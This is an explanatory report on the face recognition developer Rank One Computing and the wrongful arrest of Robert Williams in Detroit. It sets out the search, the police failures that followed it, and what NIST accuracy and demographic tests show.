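# Rank One Computing and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams

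## The company and how its software reaches the police

Rank One Computing is a Denver company that develops face recognition software, which measures how similar the faces in two pictures are. Police forces and federal agencies use it, often inside search systems that another company sells. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after a search using Rank One's algorithm listed him as a possible match for a watch thief. The case brought the company wide attention that June. Quartz called the arrest perhaps the first known wrongful arrest to result from faulty face recognition.

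### From research contractor to public company

Brendan Klare and Joshua Klontz founded Rank One in 2015. They had worked together on face recognition at Noblis, a nonprofit research contractor, and had supported the FBI's use of the technology after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, according to Washington Technology's *ROC goes public to support its expansion push* (2026). Scott Swann, who spent 18 years at the FBI, met both men while leading a case study of the bombing. Swann is now chief executive, a post Klare held in 2020. Klare is now board chair, president and chief scientist, and Klontz is chief technology officer.

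At Noblis the founders had also tested other people's algorithms. In its *Capabilities Statement* (2020), a bid to join a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, Rank One Computing says that Klare, Klontz and a colleague helped to create the test procedures and data for Janus, an earlier government programme on face recognition. Washington Technology uses a 2026 term, "vision AI", to describe the new firm's aim of analysing images and video of all kinds. In 2020 the company described itself more narrowly, as a developer of face recognition whose main business was a software development kit, the ROC SDK.

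The ROC SDK is a development kit that lets other firms build Rank One's algorithm into their own products. It contains the code that processes a picture of a face and compares it with others, along with connectors for common programming languages such as Python and Java. Rank One keeps the code to itself. In the 2020 bid it ruled out ever granting "Government Purpose Rights" in the kit, which would have allowed agencies to share the code with other contractors, arguing that private investment had paid for the algorithms. That is an ordinary commercial position, but it limits what outsiders can find out when a search goes wrong. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report*, analysed the Williams search for Williams's lawyers without access to the algorithm, and had to infer its likely design from its date. Michael King is a biometrics researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology who earlier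 managed face recognition research for US intelligence agencies. His description of how such systems work is standard in the field, but his criticism of the police is the opinion of an expert paid by one side.

Washington Technology, citing Rank One's prospectus, reported that federal agencies accounted for 81% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and that the Navy, its largest government customer, accounted for $3.3 million of unclassified work over twelve months. All other buyers, including local police, resellers and financial firms, made up the remaining 19% of revenue.

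The company now trades as ROC, but it used its legal name, Rank One Computing Corporation, when it announced the close of its first public share offering in February 2026 (ROC, 2026). It sold four million shares at $6 each, raising $24 million before fees, and planned to spend the largest part of the proceeds on engineers and scientists. In its prospectus, ROC reported 66 customers and growing demand from integrators, firms that assemble systems from bought-in components, for technology they could sell under their own brands. Its plan for growth therefore still included sales through intermediaries, which is how its algorithm had reached Michigan's police.

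Sales of ROC Watch, a video analysis product, rose from $1.3 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025, according to the accounts reproduced in edgar.tools' *Rank One Computing Corp Segments Disclosure*. The ROC SDK, the company's software development kit, also earned $5.8 million in 2025, slightly less than the year before, and total revenue was $17.0 million. In *ROC looks beyond biometrics with unified Vision AI strategy*, Singal (2026) reported in October on Swann's push into digital evidence and physical security. School systems in West Virginia have also adopted the company's technology.

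Criminal investigation remains a large part of Rank One's business, and its newest customer there is the federal government. Burt (2026), in *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC*, reported in September that the Justice Department was adding the company's face recognition and video analysis to its tools for federal criminal cases, under a contract that could top $64 million. That is almost four times what Rank One earned in 2025. A month earlier, samsearch, a service for government contractors, had listed a $4.9 million research contract between Rank One and an agency of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

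### The supply chain in Michigan

Rank One's algorithm reached Michigan's police through DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina contractor that builds search systems around other firms' algorithms. DataWorks Plus's suppliers in 2020 also included NEC, a Japanese company, and Cognitech, a smaller developer. Quartz described DataWorks Plus as one of the biggest resellers of face recognition to US police, with contracts in Detroit, Chicago, New York City and Santa Barbara, and in South Carolina, Pennsylvania and Maryland.

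Todd Pastorini, a general manager at DataWorks Plus, a reseller that chooses between algorithms, told the New York Times in June 2020 that the company did not formally measure the accuracy or bias of its systems. Its staff ran searches with poor pictures of people they knew were in a database and looked at the results, a check that he conceded was not scientific. In a passage that King quotes, the US standards institute NIST, which tests vendors' algorithms, advises the owner of a system to measure accuracy on the images that the system will actually handle. DataWorks Plus was in a good position to help its customers do so, since Rank One did not know every picture that police would put into its algorithm and the police did not know how the algorithm worked.

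Clare Garvie, who studied police use of face recognition at Georgetown University's law school, told Quartz that the public does not know which version of an algorithm a police force is running at a given time, or whether NIST tested that version. Court testimony in the Williams case identified the algorithms that the Michigan State Police were using in 2019. Their DataWorks Plus system ran two side by side, one that Rank One had developed around 2018 and one from NEC that dated from around 2011.

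Both algorithms searched the Statewide Network of Agency Photos (SNAP), which held about 49 million images in 2019 and about 55 million by 2023. It contains arrest photos, state prison service photos, and photos from driver's licences and state identity cards, including expired ones. Michigan residents can therefore appear in a police search without having a criminal record, and one person can appear several times in photos taken at different times.

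Local police can use this system without operating it. A detective sends pictures of an unknown person to the State Police, where an examiner runs the search, studies the results and may select one person. If a supervisor agrees, the State Police send back that person's name and photo as an investigative lead, a suggestion for further inquiry. Detroit police also had their own DataWorks Plus system, but they sometimes asked the State Police to run a search because their own had failed or because the state's database was larger.

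The developer has little control over what a detective at the end of this chain does. After the Williams case became public, Klare told Quartz that Detroit's use of the algorithm went against the industry's best practices, and that Rank One opposed any use of a candidate match as the source of probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Police had made the decision he objected to months earlier, based on a search in another agency's system.

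### How a one-to-many search works

Face recognition has two uses. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one comparison, checking the face in front of it against a single stored face. A detective trying to identify a thief from a picture needs a one-to-many search, which compares that picture (the probe image) with every photo in a database of known people (the gallery).

The software first looks for a face in the probe image and isolates it. If it finds none, some systems let the operator draw a box around the face or mark the eyes, nose and mouth by hand. The software then resizes the face to the dimensions the algorithm requires and may try to improve the picture. A small face from a distant camera has too few pixels, so the software adds more by estimating them from their neighbours, but these contain no new information about the person.

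Next the algorithm turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it. In modern systems, a neural network produces the template, using features that help tell people apart. It learns these features by training on many photos, and nobody can identify them by inspecting the network. Templates from different developers are not interchangeable, which is one reason Rank One's and NEC's algorithms could search the same 49 million photos and return different people.

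The system computes and stores the gallery's templates in advance, so a new search requires computing only one template, the probe's. Speed and storage still matter at this scale, and Rank One has made them selling points. In its 2020 bid, the company said its software produced templates two to six times faster than its competitors' software did, and that the templates were up to twenty times smaller.

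The algorithm then calculates a similarity score for each photo in the gallery. A higher score means that the two templates are more alike, but the score is not the probability that they belong to the same person. Algorithms don't share a common scale, so a score of 0.9 from one may mean something different from 0.9 from another. The system sorts the photos by score, and those at the top form the candidate list.

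How long that list is depends on a setting. Some systems apply a threshold, a minimum score below which they report nothing. A high threshold keeps out more strangers but also loses more true matches, and a low one does the reverse. The usual measure of the first kind of error is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. A rate that is negligible for a phone can be troublesome for a state database. If an algorithm wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, the expected number of false matches in a search of 49 million photos is

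49,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 49.

Other systems return a fixed number of candidates, however low the scores are. Examiners in Michigan testified that each of the two algorithms gave them either 243 candidates or none. King concludes from this that the threshold was either off or too low to matter.

The choice between the two settings matters most when the person in the picture is not in the gallery. Suppose police search a tiny gallery for a shoplifter, first with the shoplifter's photo in it and then without it. The names and scores are invented.

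| Photo in the gallery | Score, shoplifter present | Score, shoplifter absent |
|---|---|---|
| The shoplifter | 0.94 | (no photo) |
| Ames | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Burke | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Cole | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Dunn | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A system that always returns three candidates lists the shoplifter, Ames and Burke in the first search, and Ames, Burke and Cole in the second. Ames looks no more like the shoplifter than he did before, but he is now at the top because nobody else in the gallery is a closer match. With a threshold of 0.90, the first search would return only the shoplifter and the second would return nobody.

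However, the same threshold would exclude the shoplifter himself if the picture were so blurred that his score fell to 0.68. A list of three would still include him, one place below Ames. The argument for fixed lists is that they give an examiner a chance to find a true match that the algorithm has scored badly. But a blurred picture also makes it harder for the examiner to tell the shoplifter from Ames, which weakens this argument. A larger gallery is also more likely to contain a stranger who scores at least as high as Ames.

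King calculates that when a fixed list of 243 different candidates includes the right person, the other 242 are wrong, an error rate of 99.6%; when the right person is absent, the rate is 100%. The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the setting rather than the quality of the algorithm. An algorithm that put the right person first in every search would have the same 99.6% error rate by this measure. A place on such a list is therefore very weak evidence against anyone, and the system leaves nearly all the work of ruling people out to whoever reads the list.

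In Michigan, a State Police examiner goes through the candidates by eye and compares the most promising face with the probe image, feature by feature. The comparison form has 13 entries, including the hairline, ears, nose and jawline. The system displays similarity scores, but an examiner testified that examiners do not use them in this comparison.

How much an examiner can see depends on the picture. King judges this by a scale that Klare and the computer scientist Anil Jain proposed five years before Klare co-founded Rank One. With fewer than 30 pixels between the eyes, a picture shows only skin tone, sex and general appearance. Between 30 and 75 pixels, an examiner can measure the proportions of a face, and moles and freckles become usable only above 75. Below 30 pixels, an examiner is likely to confirm a resemblance the algorithm has already found without being able to add the detail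 that distinguishes two men who look alike. The State Police's report to the local force carries a printed warning that it is only an investigative lead and not probable cause to arrest.

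## How a face search led to Robert Williams's arrest

The fullest account of the Williams case comes from the lawsuit he brought against Detroit in 2021. Two State Police employees testified under oath about the search, and King and a former assistant police chief gave opinions as paid experts for Williams. For the lineup and the arrest, the main source is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote with a University of Michigan law clinic. The complaint contains one side's allegations, which no jury weighed because the case settled in 2024.

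### The theft and the picture

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Detroit store of the watchmaker Shinola. According to the ACLU, he was there for exactly two minutes, mostly with his back to the cameras, and the brim of a St. Louis Cardinals cap shaded his face. But a salesperson talked with him face to face for about 25 seconds in good light.

Detroit police took over the case on 6 October and, the ACLU alleges, did nothing with it for five months. On 8 March 2019 a detective asked the department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face search. An analyst there forwarded the request and three stills from the store's video to the State Police.

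Jennifer Coulson, a State Police image examiner, picked up the request from a shared mailbox. She testified in the *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) that she judged the picture suitable for a search, cropped out the other people in it and changed nothing else. The cropped picture still showed the man from head to knees, so his face filled only a small part of it.

King rotated the picture to level the eyes, cropped it to the face and estimated that about 43 by 44 pixels remained, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. He knew of no large test on faces that small. In one set of NIST tests, the average distance between the eyes ranged from 38 pixels for webcam pictures to 113 for arrest photos. Vendors at trade shows had told King that some algorithms could work with 35 pixels if the light, angle and other conditions were nearly ideal, but that false matches became much more likely below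 that. The vendors' account is second-hand, but it fits the test data. King also estimates that commercial algorithms work on a face of roughly 70 to 90 pixels a side. If so, well over half the pixels that Rank One's algorithm analysed were estimates that the software had added.

King thinks any face recognition system should have a quality gate, a filter that rejects pictures below a set standard of size, brightness and contrast. Commercial systems usually include one, he says, but the operator can turn it off. Krystal Howard, who manages the State Police unit, testified in the *Deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023) that the unit had no fixed standard for probe images. An examiner ran a picture if she felt she could later testify about the features she saw in it. The Shinola still had dim light, shadows, a hat and a low pixel count, and Howard agreed that each of these can make an identification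 less reliable.

### Ninth of 243

The search covered about 49 million photos. Rank One's algorithm returned 243 candidates, and the ninth was a photo from Robert Williams's expired driver's licence. NEC's algorithm also returned 243 candidates, but Williams was not among them. His current licence photo was in the same database, but neither algorithm returned it. The State Police searched the FBI's system at the same time. That system returns either 50 candidates or none, and in this case it returned none.

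Early press coverage did not specify which vendor's results included Williams. Criminal Legal News reported that the picture had gone through algorithms from NEC and Rank One and that he was among the results. Coulson and Howard later testified that he appeared only in Rank One's list.

It is less clear which version of Rank One's algorithm produced that list. Howard testified that DataWorks Plus had given her two version numbers for February 2019, 1.23 and 1.25, and that she could not tell which one had run the Williams search. She said the version in use in January 2023 was 1.24, which is lower than 1.25, even though the State Police had bought a plan that supplied every update automatically. At least one of these numbers may therefore be wrong, which makes it hard to match the search to a laboratory test of a particular version. Howard called NEC's algorithm "antiquated". She believed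 from memory that the State Police had used it since 2001 without paying for updates, while King dates it to about 2011.

Three results of the search could have warned the examiner that Williams was a poor candidate, but two of them are weak evidence about Williams himself. One is his absence from NEC's list, since King doubts that such an old algorithm could process the picture with any accuracy. The other is the FBI's empty result, since Howard testified that the FBI database holds no driver's licence photos. King thinks the FBI search most likely returned nothing because its software could not extract reliable features from the picture, though he does not know. If so, the empty result was a warning about the picture and would apply to any candidate.

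The absence of Williams's current licence photo from the search results is stronger evidence against the match. King estimates from Michigan's four-year licence term that the expired licence dated from 2013 and the current one from 2017, a year before the theft. If Williams had been the thief, the newer photo should have scored well too. An algorithm can still miss a true match when the probe image is this bad, so the photo's absence did not clear him. An examiner could easily check by clicking to see every photo of the same person in the database, but State Police rules did not require this. Coulson testified that she did not check whether the licence was current, and she could not recall whether she had looked for other photos of him.

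The most useful missing fact is Williams's similarity score, which would show whether Rank One's algorithm had found a strong resemblance between two different men or had merely filled its list. Howard testified that the scores are out of 1,000 and that the State Police had never asked their vendor to set a minimum. King did not receive the score. Because Williams ranked ninth and the picture was poor, he suspects that the score was well within the range of a false match, but he says he cannot be definite without the images.

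### The examiner's choice

Rank One's algorithm rated eight photos as closer to the thief than Williams's, and it was Coulson who singled him out. She testified that with a poor probe image she typically compares up to about 150 candidates, but she could not remember how many she had compared that day.

On her comparison form Coulson rated the picture "poor". Of the form's 13 entries, she marked eight as wholly or partly hidden:

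- the overall shape of the head and of the face
- the hairline
- the forehead and brow ridge
- the eyebrows
- the ears
- the chin and jawline
- the neck

She recorded the remaining features (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) as apparently consistent with Williams's photo. King answers that a picture this small lacks the detail needed to establish any distinctive shared feature. It falls in the lowest band of the scale he uses.

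Almost four years later, Coulson described a much closer resemblance. She listed the placement of Williams's features, the shape of his nostrils, the lines of his cheeks and the thickness of his lips, and said, "I loved the tip of his nose". She also named the position of the tips of his ears, though on her form she had recorded the ears as not fully visible. Her testimony is good evidence of what persuaded her, but weaker evidence that the two faces shared anything unusual, because many men have similar noses and lips.

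At noon on 11 March Coulson sent her choice to a supervisor, Angela Yankowski, who approved it four minutes later. Four minutes may be long enough to compare two faces, but Coulson sent only the lead report, which showed the still beside Williams's licence photo, without the comparison form or either candidate list. Yankowski could judge from the report whether the two men looked alike, but not whether someone else in the lists looked more like the thief. Howard testified that reviewers could open the original search and did so perhaps half the time, but she did not know whether Yankowski had.

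Detroit received the same short report, which included the usual printed warning but no similarity score or other candidates. According to King, an employee of the Crime Intelligence Unit passed it to the detective without making a separate comparison. Coulson testified that nobody in Detroit contacted her about it.

Sending the similarity score might not have helped. Tarrant (2023), in *Police Practices and Training Expert Report*, cites a Detroit crime analyst who testified that he did not know what similarity scores meant. In July 2019, the manager of the Crime Intelligence Unit had to ask the State Police what they meant. Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, served as an expert for Williams. His criticisms of the police are opinion, but here he cites testimony and emails.

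### From a lead to a warrant

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case on 14 May 2019. The ACLU says he tried to show a set of photos to people who had been in the store, but that Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and that an employee he approached in June never took part.

Bussa turned instead to Katherine Johnston, who worked for a firm that Shinola paid to prevent theft. Johnston had not been in the store that day and had seen the thief only in the video, which the police already had. On 30 July she looked at six photos, one of them Williams's current licence photo, and picked Williams. Nobody recorded how confident she was. The ACLU alleges that another detective had already told her about a face recognition match, that she compared the photos with a still she had brought with her, and that Bussa stood close by throughout.

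Even a perfectly neutral procedure would have had a basic flaw. A lineup is useful when the witness remembers the culprit, because that memory is evidence the police did not already have. Johnston had no such memory. She was asked which of six men most resembled the man in the video, and Williams's photo was among the six because software and an examiner had already found that he resembled a still from that video. Her choice nearly repeated the search, but with only five other photos to consider instead of 49 million. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* uses the term "rigged lineup" for a lineup based only on a face recognition lead. King adds that if detectives may not treat a trained examiner's choice as an identification, they had no reason to trust Johnston's.

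Bussa nonetheless presented it as one. By the ACLU's account he wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day, stating that Johnston had identified Williams and that face recognition had produced a "hit". PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes the same word from a police report on the case. The ACLU alleges that the request left out the following facts:

- Johnston had not seen the theft, and had a still in front of her when she chose.
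- Bussa had tried and failed to arrange a lineup with people who were in the store.
- The probe image was dark and blurred, with the face partly hidden.
- The matching photo came from an expired licence, and the current one had not matched.
- Police suspected the same thief in other thefts, and had a licence plate from those cases with no link to Williams.

Christopher Graveline, a senior Detroit police official, admitted the most serious of these omissions at a public meeting of the city's police board in July 2020. The ACLU quotes him as saying that the request "did not mention that it was not an in-person pick". Bussa could not have disclosed every problem with the search, because the lead report omitted NEC's list and the FBI's empty result. But he knew who Johnston was, and he had reason to notice that the State Police had matched an old photo, since he used a newer one in the lineup.

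The later checks on the request were weak. The ACLU alleges that a sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience signed it because no supervisor from Bussa's chain of command was in the office. Prosecutors authorised the request on 24 August and a magistrate approved the warrant the next day, both without having received the store video.

### Arrest and release

Police did not act on the warrant for more than four months. On 9 January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams in the driveway of his home in Farmington Hills, a Detroit suburb, in front of his wife and two daughters, aged five and two. They held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU says he spent the night on bare concrete because the crowded cell did not have enough mats.

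The next day two investigators, who were not working on the Shinola case, questioned Williams and showed him an enlarged still of the thief. He held it up next to his face and told them it was not him. The ACLU says the investigators then realised they had the wrong man but told him they had no power to release him. He left about eight hours later on a personal bond, a promise to return to court. According to King's chronology, which he compiled from material Williams's lawyers gave him, the detective on the case reached the same conclusion on 13 January. Prosecutors dismissed the charge on 23 January but reserved the right to bring it again.

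Before arresting Williams, the police had not asked him where he was on the day of the theft. The ACLU says he was driving home from work, outside Detroit. Tarrant counts the failure to interview him before the arrest among Bussa's main mistakes.

### Did the software or the police cause the arrest?

James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed his own department, calling the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" at the July 2020 meeting. His criticism supports the position Klare took for Rank One, that police had misused a candidate match. But according to Tarrant, Bussa testified in November 2022 that he still considered his actions appropriate.

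Two months later a lawyer for the city, Patrick Cunningham, asked questions that pointed to the State Police instead. Coulson and Howard confirmed to him that their agency had found the picture suitable and produced the lead, and that a supervisor had agreed. Howard also confirmed that both algorithms could have returned no candidates.

Each of these accounts starts at a different point in the chain. Set side by side, the steps show how many chances there were to stop the error:

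| Step | What it added to the error | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | A tiny, shaded face | A minimum quality standard |
| Rank One's algorithm | Williams's old photo, in ninth place | A threshold, if his score was below it |
| Examiner | The choice of Williams from two lists | A look at his current photo, or a report of no lead |
| Supervisor | Approval of a single pair of photos | A review of the form and the lists |
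| Lineup | The appearance of a witness | The salesperson, or a check of his whereabouts |
| Warrant request | A case that looked stronger than it was | An account of who Johnston was and what she had seen |

The evidence against the police is strong. The lead report carried a warning in capital letters that detectives could not make an arrest based on it, and they were able to arrest Williams only through the lineup and the warrant request. They would have needed to investigate properly even with a better algorithm. No one has shown that Rank One's algorithm overlooked the real thief. His photo may not have been in the database, as King points out, and no algorithm could have found him if it wasn't.

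Police failings turned the lead into an arrest, but Williams became the lead because of Rank One's algorithm. Its list held about one photo in every 200,000 in the database, and without it Coulson would have had no reason to look at Williams's face. With NEC's algorithm alone, the State Police would have named someone else or nobody. Only his resemblance to the thief connected Williams with the theft, and nobody added independent evidence later. Many algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces. Williams is Black, as the thief appeared to be, but one search cannot show whether this contributed to his match.

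The system's settings may share the blame with the software and the detectives. King concludes that the system "did what it was configured to do". Rank One's algorithm calculated the scores, but the State Police ran it inside DataWorks Plus's system without setting a minimum score or a fixed standard for pictures. They relied on an examiner to catch bad matches that those limits might have excluded. Whether a threshold would have protected Williams depends on his photo's score, which King never received. If the score was low, a reasonable threshold would have kept his photo off the list, and the settings deserve much of the blame. A high score would mean that the match was a serious error by the algorithm, which only the people reading the results could have caught.

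## What tests show about Rank One's accuracy, and what they leave out

To measure how often Rank One's algorithm confuses two people, a tester has to run many searches for which the right answer is already known, not just one search with a bad picture. NIST runs the best-known public tests of this kind, and Rank One bases its accuracy claims on them.

### How NIST tests an algorithm

Developers send NIST compiled programs, which NIST runs on photos it mostly keeps private so that developers cannot practise on them. NIST does not train the programs or look inside them. They are laboratory prototypes and may differ from the products police use. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 203 algorithms. Its main set of photos was 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people, and smaller sets held webcam pictures, side views and photos from the internet. NIST (2021) added photos from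 airport immigration lanes and travellers' kiosks, which the algorithms had to match with posed portraits.

In the one-to-one tests, NIST chooses a false match rate, often one in a million, and finds the score threshold that gives each algorithm that rate. It then counts the misses, which are pairs of photos of the same person that score below the threshold. This makes the algorithms comparable even though their scores use different scales. A high rank shows that an algorithm misses few true matches, but not that it makes fewer false matches than its rivals, because NIST sets the same false match rate for all of them.

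Some of the one-to-many tests also use a threshold. Others imitate a police investigation. The algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates, and NIST counts the searches that fail to put the right person first, or anywhere in the top 50. (NIST calls the first figure the "rank-1 miss rate", a term unrelated to the company's name.) Michigan's police used the software in much the same way, but here too the test counts only misses, because a list of fixed length nearly always contains strangers.

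The best algorithms of 2018 failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of 12 million people when the portraits were good. But for at least 5% of images, an algorithm could often rank the right person first with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one.

NEC made one of the two most accurate algorithms in that test. Michigan was also running NEC's software, but King dates its version to about 2011, and NIST found that error rates had fallen roughly a hundredfold since 2010. A police force therefore learns little from a vendor's rank unless it knows which version of the software it has.

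### Rank One's results since 2021

Rank One says in its March 2023 post *Analysis of Face Recognition Vendor Test Results* that its miss rate had fallen more than 100-fold in a little over five years. The Williams search took place in March 2019, early in that period, so good results from 2021 or later are poor evidence about the algorithm Michigan was using.

ROC's *Rank One surges ahead in the latest NIST FRVT Ongoing benchmark* (2021) claims 99.21% accuracy in one-to-one comparisons at a false match rate of one in a million. At that accuracy, the algorithm missed 0.79% of true pairs, or about one in 127. The release does not name the photo set, though miss rates differ widely between posed portraits and airport pictures.

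In a 2023 post, Rank One placed itself seventh of 338 developers, based on the plain average of eight miss rates from NIST's one-to-one tables. Its average was 0.61%. A plain average is legitimate, but it gives most weight to the photo sets on which algorithms do worst, and combining the rates another way could change the order. The post also gives a figure that is closer to police work. In a search of 12 million images, the algorithm put the right person first 99.87% of the time, a miss rate of 0.13%.

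Rank One's 2025 claims depend on the choice of test and of rivals. ROC (2025) announced in March that it ranked first in accuracy for law enforcement, border security and travel. According to the same announcement, its first places were for particular kinds of photo, including mugshots, and it ranked second among Western providers by average error in both one-to-one and one-to-many tests. In September ROC (2025) claimed first place among Western vendors for searches of 1.6 million people with immigration and kiosk photos, and third place worldwide in one-to-one matching. The restriction to Western vendors matters because, by Rank One's own account, Chinese companies led seven of the eight one-to-one categories in 2023.

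One miss rate reported from the September results is probably too low by a factor of 100. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gives Rank One's miss rate in those searches as "just below 0.001 percent", or one search in 100,000. NIST often writes such rates as fractions, and 0.001 as a fraction is 0.1%, or one search in 1,000. A rate of 0.1% fits the 0.13% that Rank One claimed in 2023 and the best results of 2018. A rate of 0.001% would be a sudden large improvement that the company, which eagerly advertises its gains, did not announce in words.

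In NIST's one-to-one results of March 2026, Rank One's new algorithm came fourth on mugshots and fifth on pairs of border photos, among more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Its lowest place was 14th, in a test with faces turned at least 45 degrees from the camera. In one-to-many searches, its French rival IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot test, including one with 12 million identities, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

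Rank One is therefore one of the leading developers today, at least on the photos that NIST uses. Its release history also makes the version numbers in the Williams case harder to believe. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* describes version 1.22 of the ROC SDK as the current version in 2020, and version 1.26 followed in September 2021. But Howard gave 1.23 and 1.25 as the version numbers for February 2019. If those are ROC SDK versions, both came out after the search, so neither can have produced the list that included Williams.

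The version number Howard gave for January 2023, 1.24, is plausible but not reassuring, because Rank One had released at least three newer algorithms by then. The company says each one cut average errors by about a quarter. The State Police may not have been getting the automatic updates they had paid for.

### What one in a million means for 49 million photos

A false match rate of one in a million is what Apple claims for Face ID, which unlocks its phones. It is also the rate behind the estimate of 49 false matches in a search of Michigan's database. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, gives the standard formula for the chance that a search for somebody who is not in the gallery will produce at least one false match:

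1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of people in the gallery)

If every photo showed a different person, the probability of at least one false match for Michigan would be 1 − 0.999999^49,000,000, which is almost exactly 1.

A threshold as strict as the one NIST often uses might not have kept Williams off Rank One's list, where he was ninth. If a threshold lets about 49 strangers through, ninth place is well within that number. To leave fewer than nine on average, the State Police would have needed a false match rate below about one in 5.4 million.

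The figure of 49 assumes that the laboratory rate applies unchanged outside the laboratory, and it may not. Some algorithms do not treat a search as millions of separate comparisons, and Grother says their chance of a false positive stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. For these, 49 would be too high. Michigan's gallery contains several photos of some people, so one lookalike could account for several of the 49. It also contains twins and other close relatives, whom algorithms confuse far more often than they confuse strangers.

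The quality of the picture may matter most. Grother shows a comparison in which a face of 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a larger photo of a different person. He explains that face recognition does not work as expected on very small faces. King estimates that the Shinola thief's face was about 43 by 44 pixels, which is larger but still tiny. Grother's single example does not establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that, besides hiding the right person, a bad picture can make the wrong person look like a match.

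### Race and false matches

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST IR 8280, found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young, with large variations between algorithms. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in one-to-many tests on 1.6 million FBI mugshots, Black women had higher false positive rates, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

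The study's most useful experiment for a case like Williams's, described in NIST's *Annex 16* (2019), compared Black men with white men. NIST built a gallery of 800,000 men of each race, all aged 21 to 40. It searched for 100,000 men of each race who were in the gallery and 100,000 who were not. It set each algorithm's threshold to produce a chosen rate of false positives for white men, then measured the rate for Black men at the same threshold. Because the gallery held equal numbers of each group, neither had more chances of a false match. Real galleries are not balanced, and NIST says it did not design the experiment to imitate any actual use.

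NIST charts each algorithm separately, so the general finding cannot settle how Rank One's performs. Biometric Update reported that in 2020 the company ranked itself 12th when it judged each vendor by the group on which that vendor did worst, and said that it scored higher on Black faces than on white ones. But an algorithm can score high on accuracy because it misses few true matches, and the error in Williams's case was a false match. The company's 2023 claim is more relevant because it concerns false matches. It said it ranked seventh of 406 algorithms for the smallest ratio between false match rates for West African and Eastern European faces. Neither claim covers the algorithm used in the Williams case, which dates from around 2018.

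Industry groups responded quickly to the 2019 study. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, stressed NIST's finding that the most accurate one-to-many algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. That is a fair point, but it helps only people whose police force uses one of those algorithms. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, pointed to false match rates below 1% despite the differences. Such rates may be tolerable for a one-to-one check, but in a search of 49 million photos, a rate of 1% would mean 490,000 false matches.

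The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes a better argument, which is that NIST tests whatever developers send, including early work, and the weaker algorithms are less likely to end up in products. But products stay in use for years, and a police force can still be running an algorithm long after its vendor has developed a better one, as Michigan's old NEC algorithm shows.

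Grother reports that most algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests since 2019 still have false match rates that depend on who is in the photos. At the same threshold, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics had a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. In a one-to-many test, NIST set thresholds so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women would give a false positive. At its threshold, one algorithm gave a false positive in one in 16 searches for East Asian women.

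Better cameras would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which compares algorithms on high-quality portraits, explains that false matches of this kind occur even in pristine photos. One possible cause is that a developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

Who is in the gallery can make things better or worse. Grother gives a simplified example in which people are only ever mistaken for members of their own group:

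| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that a search gives a false positive | 20% | 0.8% |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

Group A makes up a fifth of the gallery but has 25 times as many false positives. If police also searched for members of group A more often, the gap in the number of false positives would widen, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

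### Pictures outside the tests

The 2019 demographic study used mugshots, photos from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures of travellers entering the United States, according to ITIF. It used no surveillance video. In every case someone was photographing the person for an official purpose, unlike in the Shinola video. The study is good evidence that many algorithms of the time mixed up people in some groups more often than in others, but it does not show how large the difference would be for a dim still from a shop.

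Poor light could work against Black suspects in a second way. NIST notes that under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people raise the rate of misses. If a search returns a fixed number of candidates and misses the culprit, an innocent person takes the culprit's place on the list. Nobody knows whether this happened in the Williams search.

Grother says a face recognition search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent and leading one, the person is in the database, the photo there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is good enough. Even then, he allows for exceptions such as twins. A company's algorithm can therefore rank near the top of NIST's tables and still list an innocent man when a search does not meet these conditions. The Williams search did not meet the condition on image quality and may not have met others.

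NIST's 2019 search tests also left out the people who review candidate lists. Grother treats a police search as a system of an algorithm and a human reviewer, both of which make errors. He thinks algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces. People may still be better at ruling somebody out, by spotting a small feature that appears in only one of the two pictures. Coulson's job required this, but the Shinola picture showed almost no such features.

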